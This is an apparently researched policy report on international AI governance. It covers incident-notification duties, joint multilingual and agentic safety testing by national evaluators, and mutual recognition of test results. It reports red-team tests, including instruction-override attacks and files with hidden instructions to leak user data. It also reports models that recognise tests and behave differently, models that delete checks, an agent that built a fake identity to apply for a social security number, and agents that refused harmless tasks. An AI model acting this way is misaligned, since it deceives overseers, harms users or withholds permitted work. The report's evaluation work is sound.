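In nuclear safety and public health, governments do have legal duties to give warning. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government did not publicly acknowledge it until the evening of 28 April, after monitors at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September, and it took effect a month later.

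The convention applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could cross a border and matter for another state's radiological safety. The government must "forthwith" tell the states that may be affected what happened, when and where, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must then promptly give them the information they need to limit the damage. Each government names a contact point, and the agency's is available around the clock.

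States have a mixed record of warning each other about nuclear accidents. In June 2008, Slovenia warned its neighbours within hours of a coolant leak at its Krško plant, although no radiation escaped and it mistakenly labelled an early message as an exercise. In autumn 2017, monitors across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists later traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied an accident there and sent no notice. The amounts that reached Europe were too small to harm health, so Russia could have argued that the duty to notify didn't apply even if the source was on its territory.

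The International Health Regulations (2005) are more precise. A government has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and then 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) if the event may be an international emergency. It must notify the WHO if the event meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it may spread abroad, and it may lead to restrictions on travel or trade. The WHO can also act on reports from other sources and ask the government to verify them. The government then has 24 hours to give at least a first reply.

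On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China found a public statement about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health authority. The WHO asked the Chinese government for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, later than the regulations allow. Because the WHO had the power to use other sources, it didn't have to wait for a formal notice before asking questions.

Emily Chan and colleagues studied WHO outbreak reports from 1996 to 2009 and found that outbreaks were discovered and publicly announced faster over time. Only some of this improvement can be due to the 2005 regulations, because the study period began long before they took effect in 2007 and the internet spread during the same years.

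GCSP suggests a 72-hour reporting window for AI incidents and argues that this would match practice in nuclear power and public health. The public health comparison holds if the 48 hours for assessment and the 24 for notification are counted together. The nuclear convention doesn't specify a number of hours. In both fields, governments notify an international body or other governments, and AI has no equivalent step.

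AI incidents are also harder to detect from abroad than nuclear accidents or disease outbreaks, because radiation drifts across borders and patients turn up in foreign hospitals. An intrusion by an AI agent may go unnoticed or leave nothing that identifies the developer. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email.

### Warnings before and during training

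A government might prefer to learn about a dangerous model before it causes harm. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) suggests that developers disclose the planned dates, compute, data, security measures and expected capabilities of a large training run. Evaluators could then reserve staff, and cyber agencies could help protect the data centre. Governments could also check the figures against one another, and question a developer that predicts a modest model but reports an enormous amount of compute.

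The EU already requires one early notice. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or of knowing that it will. Suppose Birch, the invented start-up with a model of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, trains it at a steady pace over 100 days. It passes the threshold on day 5, after a twentieth of the work, so the Commission should be notified by day 19. Birch presumably knew the size of the run when it planned it, so its notice may be due before training starts.

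The Commission learns from the notice that a large model is coming, but little about what it will be able to do. Developers can't predict that reliably, so Belfield also wants to know how they will watch for unexpected capabilities during training. In the United States, the executive order of June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days' access before release. The developer may already have been using the model internally for some time before that access begins.

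These early warnings go mainly to the developer's own government. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, sixteen companies promised to give "trusted actors, including their respective home governments" details that are too sensitive to publish. The companies decide whether a foreign government also counts as a trusted actor.

### Why developers and governments hold back

Developers have commercial reasons to disclose little. Belfield notes that training dates and compute can reveal a company's costs and release plans to its competitors, and that details of its security could help attackers. An incident report may also lead to bad publicity, a fine or a lawsuit. California reduces the risk of bad publicity by exempting incident reports from its public records law. Confidentiality makes it easier for developers to tell a regulator, but it doesn't help other potential victims unless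 the regulator warns them.

Waiting for certainty before reporting an incident also has disadvantages. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that evidence of what led to an incident is often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a developer learns of it. Kwon said OpenAI had learned that it was better to warn people with partial information than to wait. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Such a requirement would at least spare a company from looking worse than its competitors for being the only one to disclose an incident.

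Governments also have reasons not to report a danger. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus to the WHO on 24 November 2021, and within two days Britain, the United States and others had announced travel restrictions on southern Africa. If a government reports a dangerous AI model, other countries could similarly block products from that country's developers. The government might also reveal what its intelligence agencies know, or lose a capability that its hackers wanted to use.

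A victim may not want publicity either. During the Medicare response, the head of information security at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to promise not to disclose anything about the breach unless both agreed. A few days of silence can give staff time to fix a weakness, but another government with the same weakness would have stayed unprotected in the meantime.

More reporting could also make important warnings easier to miss. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. If each of those notifications had triggered a call on a hotline between governments, officials would soon have stopped treating the calls as urgent. A workable arrangement might send every report to technical staff and reserve the hotline for incidents that are still under way, could kill people or could look like an attack by a state. The sender would have to decide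 early whether an incident qualified, often with little more information than OpenAI had on 12 August.

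## Can national evaluators agree on how to test a model?

A government that receives a danger notice has to decide whether to trust the test behind it. That depends partly on whether its own evaluator would have got the same result. National evaluators have compared methods since 2024, mostly through the International Network, which has ten members. The scores they measured on a simple maths test became similar once they had shared code and fixed errors. They have had more trouble with tests that require judging whether an answer is harmful. They haven't yet written common guidance on testing agents, which are models that plan and use tools by themselves.

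### From Seoul to San Diego

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the EU announced a "shared ambition" to build a network for the science of AI safety. Their statement lists things they might do together, such as creating tests, sharing information about models and monitoring incidents (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024).

Six months later, in San Francisco, government bodies from nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Kenya had not signed in Seoul. Germany and Italy had, but did not join as separate members.

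In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) calls itself a forum and plans work on research, testing, guidance and inclusion, each qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". It has no legal powers, so it can't make a developer hand over a model, set a threshold or stop a release, and its members don't have to use its methods. Jackson (2024) reports in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* that the US became the network's first chair. Members also agreed that risk assessments should have six qualities, including transparency, comprehensiveness and reproducibility.

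In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. All ten stayed, and the UK became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. By then the members had completed three joint testing exercises.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
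|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models in each of two parts |
| Languages | 14 in one of the three tests | 10 | 9 in the fraud and data-leak tests |
| Size | Three public benchmarks | Over 6,000 translated prompts; about 130,800 attempts at cyber tests | 156 fraud and data-leak tasks per language; 119 hacking tasks |
| Who ran the tests | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore in all languages, Japan and Australia in one each; UK for cyber | Singapore for fraud and leaks; UK, EU and Australia for hacking |
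| Largest disagreement | 9.4 points between two evaluators | 18.9% of verdicts, between a grading model and people | 41% of verdicts, between a grading model and people |

### Maths and reading, November 2024

The first exercise used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. American, British and Singaporean evaluators gave Meta's Llama model school maths problems (GSM8K) and a reading test in which some questions have no answer (SQuAD 2.0). The US team also ran a test in fourteen languages, in which the model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The members knew that the maths and reading tests were probably too easy to separate good models, but they wanted to compare methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these scores:

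| Evaluator | Maths problems correct | Reading score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 |

Scores on the maths test GSM8K initially differed by up to 6.5 points. The three teams exchanged code and records of the model's answers, and found that their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and that the teams had set different limits on how long the model could reason. Correcting these differences raised Singapore's score by 6.3 points and reduced the gap between the highest and lowest scores to 1.6 points. GSM8K's standard test set has 1,319 problems, so if Singapore used all of them, the correction changed the marks on about 83, although the model was the same.

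The reading scores differed because the teams prompted the model differently. The British and Singaporean teams gave it basic instructions, and Singapore added four worked examples. The US team told it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the prompt. The British score is perhaps a better guide to what an ordinary user would get, and the American score to what a determined user could get. A regulator worried about criminals would probably want the American score.

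### Ten languages, February 2025

The second exercise tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the Network started with 699 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to bypass safeguards. Evaluators translated the prompts or checked machine translations, though they covered only part of the set for some languages. A third model then graded the answers, and staff who knew each language checked the grades.

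People judged 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against attempts to bypass them. In Japan's own tests of one model, attacks that tried to override its instructions succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English.

The grading model and the human reviewers disagreed on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. In four of the ten languages they disagreed on 5 per cent or less. Disagreements most often arose when the tested model gave a warning followed by harmful information, and the grading model accepted the answer because of the warning. The reviewers could see the grading model's verdict before giving their own, and might have disagreed with it more often if they had not.

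Human reviewers also disagreed with one another. One model gave similar answers in English and French when asked how a rogue agent had disabled copyright enforcement. The French reviewer thought the answer was detailed enough to act on, but the English reviewer did not. Some Korean reviewers changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. Canadian reviewers found that a prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* didn't work as a test of piracy, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Even so, Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80 per cent of the differences between English and non-English verdicts to real differences in the models' answers.

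The UK led a separate cyber part, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Testers ran Mistral Large ten times on each of 40 hacking tasks in two languages, and ten times on each of 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark. The summary gives no success rates. The main lesson was that testers spent less time afterwards working out why results differed because they had all used the same prompts and the same software, Inspect.

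### Agents, July 2025

The third exercise was the largest, and the United States was not among the listed participants. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that part in full. Each agent could use simulated tools, such as an email account. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's data to a stranger. Kenya wrote some of the fraud tasks, and France and Korea repeated parts of the exercise with other models and settings.

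On average, one agent passed 46 per cent of the tasks and the other 23 per cent, far below the rates for ordinary chat in February. An agent could fail by behaving dangerously, but also by refusing a harmless request or being unable to use its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. A regulator would therefore need separate figures for dangerous behaviour and incompetence.

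Two other models graded the agents. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human graders on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. In some cases, an agent started a criminal task and then stopped to ask a question. The human graders counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some grading models counted it as a pass because the agent hadn't finished the task.

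Evaluators from the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the hacking part. They gave two open models ten attempts at each of 119 tasks, 40 from a benchmark called Cybench and 79 from an easier one called Intercode. They then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the results most. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference, and allowing twice as much text per attempt produced almost no extra successes.

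Making the models' output more random reduced the success rate of one model but not the other. Seah and colleagues say the affected model was Model E, whereas UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* says it was Model F. On Intercode, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not in others, and the other model had mixed results on 39. An evaluator that allowed only one attempt per task could therefore have recorded either a pass or a fail on about half the tasks.

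The three evaluators divided the settings among themselves, so this part of the exercise shows how much the settings matter but not how closely the evaluators would agree if they all ran the same test.

### One model on both sides of a legal line

Suppose two countries test the model made by Birch, the invented start-up, on the same 40 hacking tasks, and both block any model that completes at least half of them.

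The first country's evaluator gives Birch's model plain instructions. The model completes 18 of 40 tasks (45 per cent), and the country allows it. The second country's evaluator advises the model to plan before it acts. The model then completes 21 tasks (52.5 per cent), and the country blocks it. The 7.5-point difference is smaller than the one between the British and American reading scores.

Grading could have the same effect. The model might have solved two more tasks under the plain instructions but written the answers in a format that the scoring program didn't recognise. An evaluator that read the records would count 20 tasks, exactly half, and the first country would have to block the model too.

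Chance can also affect the result. Suppose a model has a 45 per cent chance of completing each of 40 tasks, independently of the others. It will complete 18 on average, but in about 32 per cent of runs it will complete 20 or more. If the evaluator averages ten runs, the chance that the average reaches 20 falls to about 2.5 per cent. More runs don't correct for the choice of prompt or grader, because every run uses the same ones.

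In one Japanese test of 400 prompts from the February 2025 exercise, the grading model rejected 41 of the tested model's answers, while people rejected 81. The share of acceptable answers was therefore about 90 per cent by the grading model's count and 80 per cent by the human count. If a law had required 85 per cent, the tested model would have passed only by the grading model's count.

Legislators could reduce the problem by specifying the prompts, the grader and the number of runs, and by requiring a second test when a score is close to the threshold. A fixed method would make scores easier to compare, but it could also make them less accurate, because a fixed prompt may suit one model better than another and developers could train their models to do well on it.

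### The best-practice document

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guidance on these choices, *Best Practice*, at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance covers automated tests, in which a program or another model marks the answers. It is written mainly for third-party evaluators who use existing benchmarks, and it isn't binding.

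An evaluator should first write down why it is testing the model and exactly which ability it wants to measure. It should then choose a benchmark of suitable difficulty and check whether the model might have seen the answers in training. Before the main test, it divides the questions into three groups: two to five questions for initial experiments, 70 to 80 per cent for improving the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the reported score. Keeping the last group separate prevents the evaluator from adjusting the test until the model scores highly on those questions.

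The evaluator should also run each question several times, report the uncertainty and keep complete records, including the model's version and settings and whether its safeguards were on. If a model does the grading, people should check a representative sample of its grades. The Network also recommends looking for cheating, such as a model that finds the answers online or deletes the checks it is supposed to pass.

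The guidance requires consistent grading but allows different prompts when the aim is to measure each model's best performance. The British and American teams could both have followed it in 2024 and still published reading scores more than nine points apart. Readers would have known why the scores differed, but a law with a single threshold would have needed to specify which score counted.

Dividing the questions works badly for small tests. If an evaluator reserved 20 to 30 per cent of Cybench's 40 tasks for the reported score, that score would be based on only 8 to 12 tasks, and one extra success would raise it by between 8 and 12.5 percentage points. The Network says its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions usually matters more.

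The guidance doesn't set a minimum number of runs or an acceptable level of uncertainty. It also leaves open which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritise, and whether a cheaper version of a test is good practice. It excludes the interpretation of results, so evaluators could follow every step and still disagree about whether a model is too dangerous to release.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises separate papers in which members have suggested answers to some of these questions. France's evaluator recommends starting with the decision that the test will inform and running quick tests before expensive ones. Canada's evaluator says evaluators should publish as much as possible about their methods but withhold dangerous material, such as prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Another government could then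 check how a test was run, but might need a confidential arrangement to repeat it.

### Hacking, weapons and loss of control

The Network's guidance has its largest gaps in testing for the risks that most concern governments. It excludes tests of agents and safeguards, assessments by specialists, studies of whether a model helps people carry out a task, and tests of how a model tends to behave.

Hacking is the easiest of the three main risks to test automatically, because a program can check whether an agent found a hidden file on a practice network. But the practice network has to work properly. In the July 2025 exercise, the models ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. UK AISI says the models could still have solved these tasks in other ways, but that the faults may have lowered their scores. The Network expects much of its guidance to apply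 to agents too, and refers evaluators to other work on tools and secure test environments.

An automated test can show that a model knows certain facts about biological weapons. If the model fails, the evaluator has some reassurance, provided they tried hard enough to get the answers out. But passing doesn't establish whether the model could help a novice make a weapon, which is why Righetti objected to relying on such tests. Finding out would require a study comparing people who use the model with people who use an ordinary internet search, and specialists to judge the results.

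Automated benchmarks are least informative about loss of control, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would if it thought nobody was checking. In the July 2025 exercise, one agent created a fake identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while describing the task as a simulation. The Network tells evaluators to report such remarks, but it accepts that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that nobody yet has a settled way to measure this.

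For all three risks, the guidance is most useful for a cheap first round of testing. A high score on a hacking or biology benchmark can justify a more expensive study, but a good score on an automated benchmark is weak evidence that a model will stay under control. The Network plans to write guidance on agents next.

### Agreements between two evaluators

Pairs of evaluators have tested frontier models before their release, which the Network's exercises did not set out to do. The UK and the US agreed in April 2024 to develop tests together. That autumn they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December.

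The two institutes ran "separate but complementary" tests in both cases, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) and NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. They shared their findings with the developers before release. Dividing the work let them cover more risks in a short time, but it provided little evidence of whether they would get the same result from the same test. For Claude, they published only the American results on biology, so outsiders couldn't compare the two institutes' biology findings.

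This kind of cooperation depends on both evaluators having access to the model. The White House has reportedly asked that new models be kept from British testers, which would delay their access.

In October 2026 the UK and Canada renewed their May 2024 partnership on AI safety science. According to the text carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, the two governments will work on compatible security standards, share more information (through Five Eyes channels if it is sensitive), and regularly exchange findings on what frontier models can do and how to test them. They will also explore staff exchanges and "coordinated evaluation activities". They did not name a model to test together or promise to accept each other's results.

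Two close allies can share material they might not show to all ten members of the Network, such as prompts that extract instructions for a weapon. Staff exchanges could also help with the disagreements over grading, since reviewers who work through difficult cases together may learn to judge them the same way. But if every pair of evaluators developed its own methods, the ten members could end up with 45 separate arrangements.

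### Is the new name a retreat from safety?

The Network's new name can be read as a retreat from safety. MLex headlined its report *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The US government had already turned its own AI Safety Institute into CAISI, and NIST later removed "safety" from the name of its AI consortium, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US government says that CAISI takes part to further technical practices that promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence", but it doesn't mention reducing catastrophic risk.

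The Network's plans have also narrowed. In 2024 its members wanted a shared approach to interpreting tests, but the 2026 guidance does not include one. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says evaluators have not settled whether to use "risk models", which explain how the ability being measured could lead to real harm. Without such an explanation, a government would find it hard to justify blocking a release based on a score.

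The members may instead have chosen work on which they could agree. The joint exercises were about measurement from the start. The first, held under the Network's old name, used school maths problems. In February 2025 the Network warned readers not to treat its results as evidence that any model was unsafe or fit for release. The United States may also find it easier to cooperate on measurement than on regulation. It was not listed as a participant in the July 2025 exercise, but CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting that December.

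The second reading fits the testing work better, because the exercises revealed little about whether any model was too dangerous even before the Network changed its name. But the Network did retreat in its plans for interpretation, which governments would need to turn a shared test into a shared rule. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, is more positive about the Network. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) calls it one of the most tangible results of the international AI summits and wants to link it to the UN's scientific panel on AI so that more countries help decide what evaluators measure.

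## When can one country accept another's test results?

By December 2026, no government had publicly agreed to accept another's test of a frontier model in place of its own. Even the UK and Canada had promised only to exchange findings. Older fields suggest that acceptance is possible but slow. American and European drug regulators took two decades, including one failed attempt, to rely fully on each other's factory inspections. Aviation regulators relied on each other more readily, and a dangerous aircraft entered service around the world.

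### Results, testers and rules

A government can accept foreign results, foreign testers or foreign rules, and its choice can determine whether a model goes on sale. Suppose again that Birch's model completes 18 of 40 hacking tasks, or 45 per cent. Its home country allows the model because the limit there is 50 per cent, but a host country blocks any model that completes at least 40 per cent.

Under mutual recognition of test results, the host accepts the 45 per cent figure without repeating the test, then applies its own pass mark and blocks the model. The OECD's chemicals system works this way. Since 1981, members have had to accept safety data produced under agreed test guidelines and laboratory rules, but each country still decides whether a chemical is safe enough to sell.

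Under mutual recognition of testers, the host country lets the home country's evaluator run the host's test, with the host's prompts and pass mark. Birch deals with one evaluator for both markets, but that evaluator has to run two tests. If the host's prompts draw out more of the model's ability, the model might complete 21 tasks, and the host would block it by a wider margin.

Under equivalence of rules, the host country decides that the home country's regime protects people as well as its own does. Birch's pass at home is then enough for the model to go on sale in the host country, even though it would have failed the host's own test.

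The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires members to accept foreign test results "whenever possible", but only if they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equal assurance. Members must also give "positive consideration" to treating foreign technical regulations as equivalent. So even if the agreement does cover AI models, a government can refuse results from a foreign evaluator it doubts.

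### What has to be in place

| Requirement | To accept results | To accept testers | To accept rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable methods | Same test, or a known way to convert scores | Foreign tester can run the host's test | Methods may differ if they protect equally well |
| Accredited testers | Needed | Needed, and the main safeguard | Home regulator's responsibility |
| Access to evidence | Full records of each test | Records on request | Results and enforcement history |
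| Audit of the other side | Laboratories | Laboratories and whoever accredits them | The whole regime |
| Right to suspend | One result or laboratory | One laboratory | The whole arrangement |

Few testing methods are comparable yet. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) covers safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. It finds that developers' attack tests and benchmark scores follow no common standard, so outsiders struggle to verify or reproduce them. It recommends agreed testing protocols, shared collections of benchmarks and incident data, and templates with optional sections for particular countries. The templates would let Birch reuse evidence in several countries even if their governments never agreed on a pass mark.

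Accreditation is well developed for ordinary products. More than forty organisations certify wood under the standards of the Forest Stewardship Council, and a single body accredits those certifiers (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023, *International Governance of Civilian AI*). For electrical goods, the International Electrotechnical Commission has test bodies review one another and forbids countries to repeat a test. General standards for competent laboratories could apply to AI evaluators too. But a laboratory's good record-keeping is weak evidence that its staff can draw out a model's knowledge of biological weapons, and no established accreditation covers that skill.

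The host also needs more than a final score, because some models recognise when they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) warns that a developer may see how its model behaves both in tests and in ordinary use, while regulators see only the tests. It proposes that national evaluators keep a shared registry of safety claims, showing which institute audited each claim and with what restrictions. If an entry showed that Birch's model refused to help with hacking when used through a chat window, a host could accept that claim and still demand a test of the model with network tools.

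A test result applies to one version of a model, with particular safeguards and tools, and a developer can change any of these in a day. An agreement to recognize another country's results would also have to specify which changes invalidate them. Otherwise, governments would soon be accepting results for models no longer in use.

### Openings in current AI law

California can accept federal rules in place of its own, but only for incident reports. Under the text of SB 53 published by Counsel Stack, the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting standards "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard no longer has to report separately to California, but if it breaks that standard, it also violates California's law. The office must withdraw the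 designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

This is a small but complete equivalence scheme. Because guidance documents qualify, California could make a voluntary federal reporting standard binding on developers that choose to follow it. But the clause doesn't cover safety frameworks, tests or foreign law, so a report to the AI Office in Brussels can't replace one to California.

Under Article 39 of the EU AI Act, a body from outside the EU may do the work of a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has authorised to check certain products against EU rules. The body's country must have an agreement with the EU, and the body must meet the EU's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 39*). Under Recital 127, the Commission should pursue such agreements (reproduced by Springlex, 2024).

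Article 39 almost certainly doesn't cover tests of frontier models under Article 55. The European Commission's *Article 39* places the provision in the chapter on high-risk AI systems, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 39* defines conformity assessment only by the requirements for those systems. The duties on frontier models are in a different chapter, which gives notified bodies no role. If a company built Birch's model into a high-risk product, a foreign body might be able to check the product, but that check wouldn't establish whether the model could break into a hospital's network.

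The EU Code of Practice is more flexible in practice. Its criteria for outside evaluators are expertise, security and independence, and they don't have to be European. A developer could presumably hire a British or American evaluator and include the findings in its report to the AI Office. It could also reuse a test done for CAISI or AISI if the test met the Code's standards and the evaluator allowed it to share the results. But the Code doesn't require the AI Office to accept a result that another regulator has accepted.

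The Code exempts a model from outside evaluation if it is similar to a safe one. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the safe model must already have been shown to comply with the Code, so one that had passed only a foreign test wouldn't count. Signatories may, however, be able to rely on international standards that cover the same topics as the Code. If someone writes a good enough common standard for testing hacking ability, it could therefore enter EU practice without a treaty.

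### The EU-US agreement of 1998

The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in May 1998, and it took effect that December. In most of the six sectors it covered, each side kept its own rules but agreed to let laboratories on the other side test products against them. An American maker of radio equipment could then get European approval from an American laboratory.

| Sector | What happened |
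|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | Worked, after a transition period |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (interference between devices) | Worked, after a transition period |
| Recreational boats | Worked |
| Electrical safety | Never operated |
| Medical devices | Never fully operated |
| Inspections of medicine factories | First attempt failed; a new annex replaced it in 2017 |

In telecommunications, the US regulator already let private certifiers handle routine approvals, so adding European ones was a small change. For workplace electrical safety, however, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration insisted on assessing each European laboratory through its usual procedure, while the EU expected it to accept laboratories that European governments had chosen.

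The medicines annex gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) three years to decide whether inspectors from the fifteen countries then in the EU were as good as its own. The work was still unfinished when the period ended in 2001. Trade officials had led the negotiations, but the FDA would have taken the blame if a foreign inspector missed a contaminated factory.

National evaluators resemble the FDA more than the telecommunications regulator. They do much of the testing themselves, sometimes with secret material, and their governments would have to explain any attack that a foreign test did not predict. If diplomats reached an agreement without the evaluators, it would probably stall, as the medicines annex did.

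### The second attempt on medicines

The FDA and the EU succeeded later, when they began assessing each other before reaching an agreement instead of afterward. In 2012 Congress gave the FDA clear authority to rely on foreign inspections. From 2014, FDA staff watched European countries audit one another's inspectors, and European officials assessed the FDA. They agreed on a new annex in January 2017, and that August they settled how the FDA could share complete inspection reports, including trade secrets.

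The FDA recognised the authorities of the first eight EU member states on 1 November 2017. It added others as it finished assessing them, ending in July 2019 with Slovakia, the last of the EU's then 28 members. Each side now normally relies on the other to inspect the factories in that other side's territory, so it can send its own inspectors to riskier places. European importers no longer have to retest each batch of most medicines from the United States. Either side can still inspect a factory itself or suspend its recognition of an authority.

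The agreement covers only whether a factory follows good manufacturing practice, and each side still decides separately whether to approve a medicine. It initially left out vaccines and products made from blood plasma. American and European manufacturing rules had already been broadly similar for decades, whereas evaluators of frontier models published their first common guidance in July 2026.

Even so, the order of the steps could suit frontier testing. Evaluators could first watch one another run tests, then agree on how to share confidential records, and then accept results from the first competent partner without waiting for all ten. They could start with results from tests that a program can check, such as hacking tasks, and leave judgements about loss of control to each country.

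### The Boeing 737 MAX

Under a US-EU aviation agreement in force since 2011, the authority where an aircraft is designed certifies it. The other authority then "validates" the certificate, focusing on new features and differences between the two sets of rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, validated it later that month.

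The Boeing 737 MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made the software more powerful after an early safety assessment. Boeing employees did much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. An international review found in October 2019 that the FAA hadn't been sufficiently aware of how MCAS worked, partly because it had received information in fragments.

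EASA had relied on the FAA, which had relied on Boeing. A host country that accepted foreign test results for a model would depend on a similar chain, because the home evaluator usually gets its access and much of its information from the developer. Concentrating on new features is a sensible way to avoid duplicated work, but it helps only if the developer identifies those features honestly and tells the evaluator when they change.

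Countries' right to suspend the Boeing 737 MAX worked better than the original checks. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, and EASA followed on 12 March. The FAA, the home regulator, did not ground it until 13 March. If other countries had been required to wait for the FAA, the aircraft would have flown longer.

EASA then took back some of the work it had left to the FAA, insisting on approving Boeing's design changes itself and running its own test flights. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly in November 2020, and EASA did so ten weeks later. The aviation agreement stayed in force, but EASA has examined the critical systems of new Boeing aircraft more closely since then. Recognition has become less of a yes-or-no decision, and the amount of rechecking depends on how much one regulator trusts the other.

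### Forty-five agreements or one

If ten jurisdictions each made a separate agreement with every other, they would need 45 agreements. If both sides of every agreement audited each other, there would be 90 audits in each cycle. Under one common agreement, a shared team could audit each member once per cycle, for a total of ten audits. An eleventh member would need ten new agreements and 20 more audits per cycle under separate agreements, but one signature and one audit under the common agreement.

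The common agreement is cheaper to run but harder to reach. Suppose each of the ten governments has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a particular text, independently of the others. The chance that all ten accept it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. The chance that both governments in any given pair accept it is 81 per cent, so on average about 36 of the 45 separate agreements would succeed.

Governments can avoid this choice by writing one text that takes effect among whichever members sign it. They could also let each member recognise some kinds of test and refuse others. The 1998 agreement shows that this can work, since failure in electrical safety didn't stop cooperation in telecommunications.

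### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries. It would set minimum standards and check whether each country had adopted and could enforce them. National regulators would continue to supervise developers. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

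The standards might require licences for training and releasing large models, for the firms that train them, and for large data centres. Trager and colleagues' example threshold for models is 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's current figure.

The idea comes from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well countries supervise their airlines, and national regulators act on its standards. After the US Federal Aviation Administration downgraded Mexico's safety rating in May 2021, Mexican airlines couldn't add flights to the United States until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023.

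Certifying countries has some advantages over recognising individual tests. Foreign inspectors wouldn't need to see a developer's secrets, because its home regulator would examine them. A small country without an evaluator could ask the new organisation to monitor its companies. Members would have to write the import ban into their own laws before being certified, so a violator would be punished automatically unless governments acted together to prevent it.

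In their proposal, Trager and colleagues said they assumed that the leading AI countries would soon adopt licensing or something close to it. That has mostly not happened, and developers in the EU, the United States and the UK can still release models without a licence. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for limiting risky deployments. The proposal could still work, because Trager and colleagues designed it to fit several kinds of regulation.

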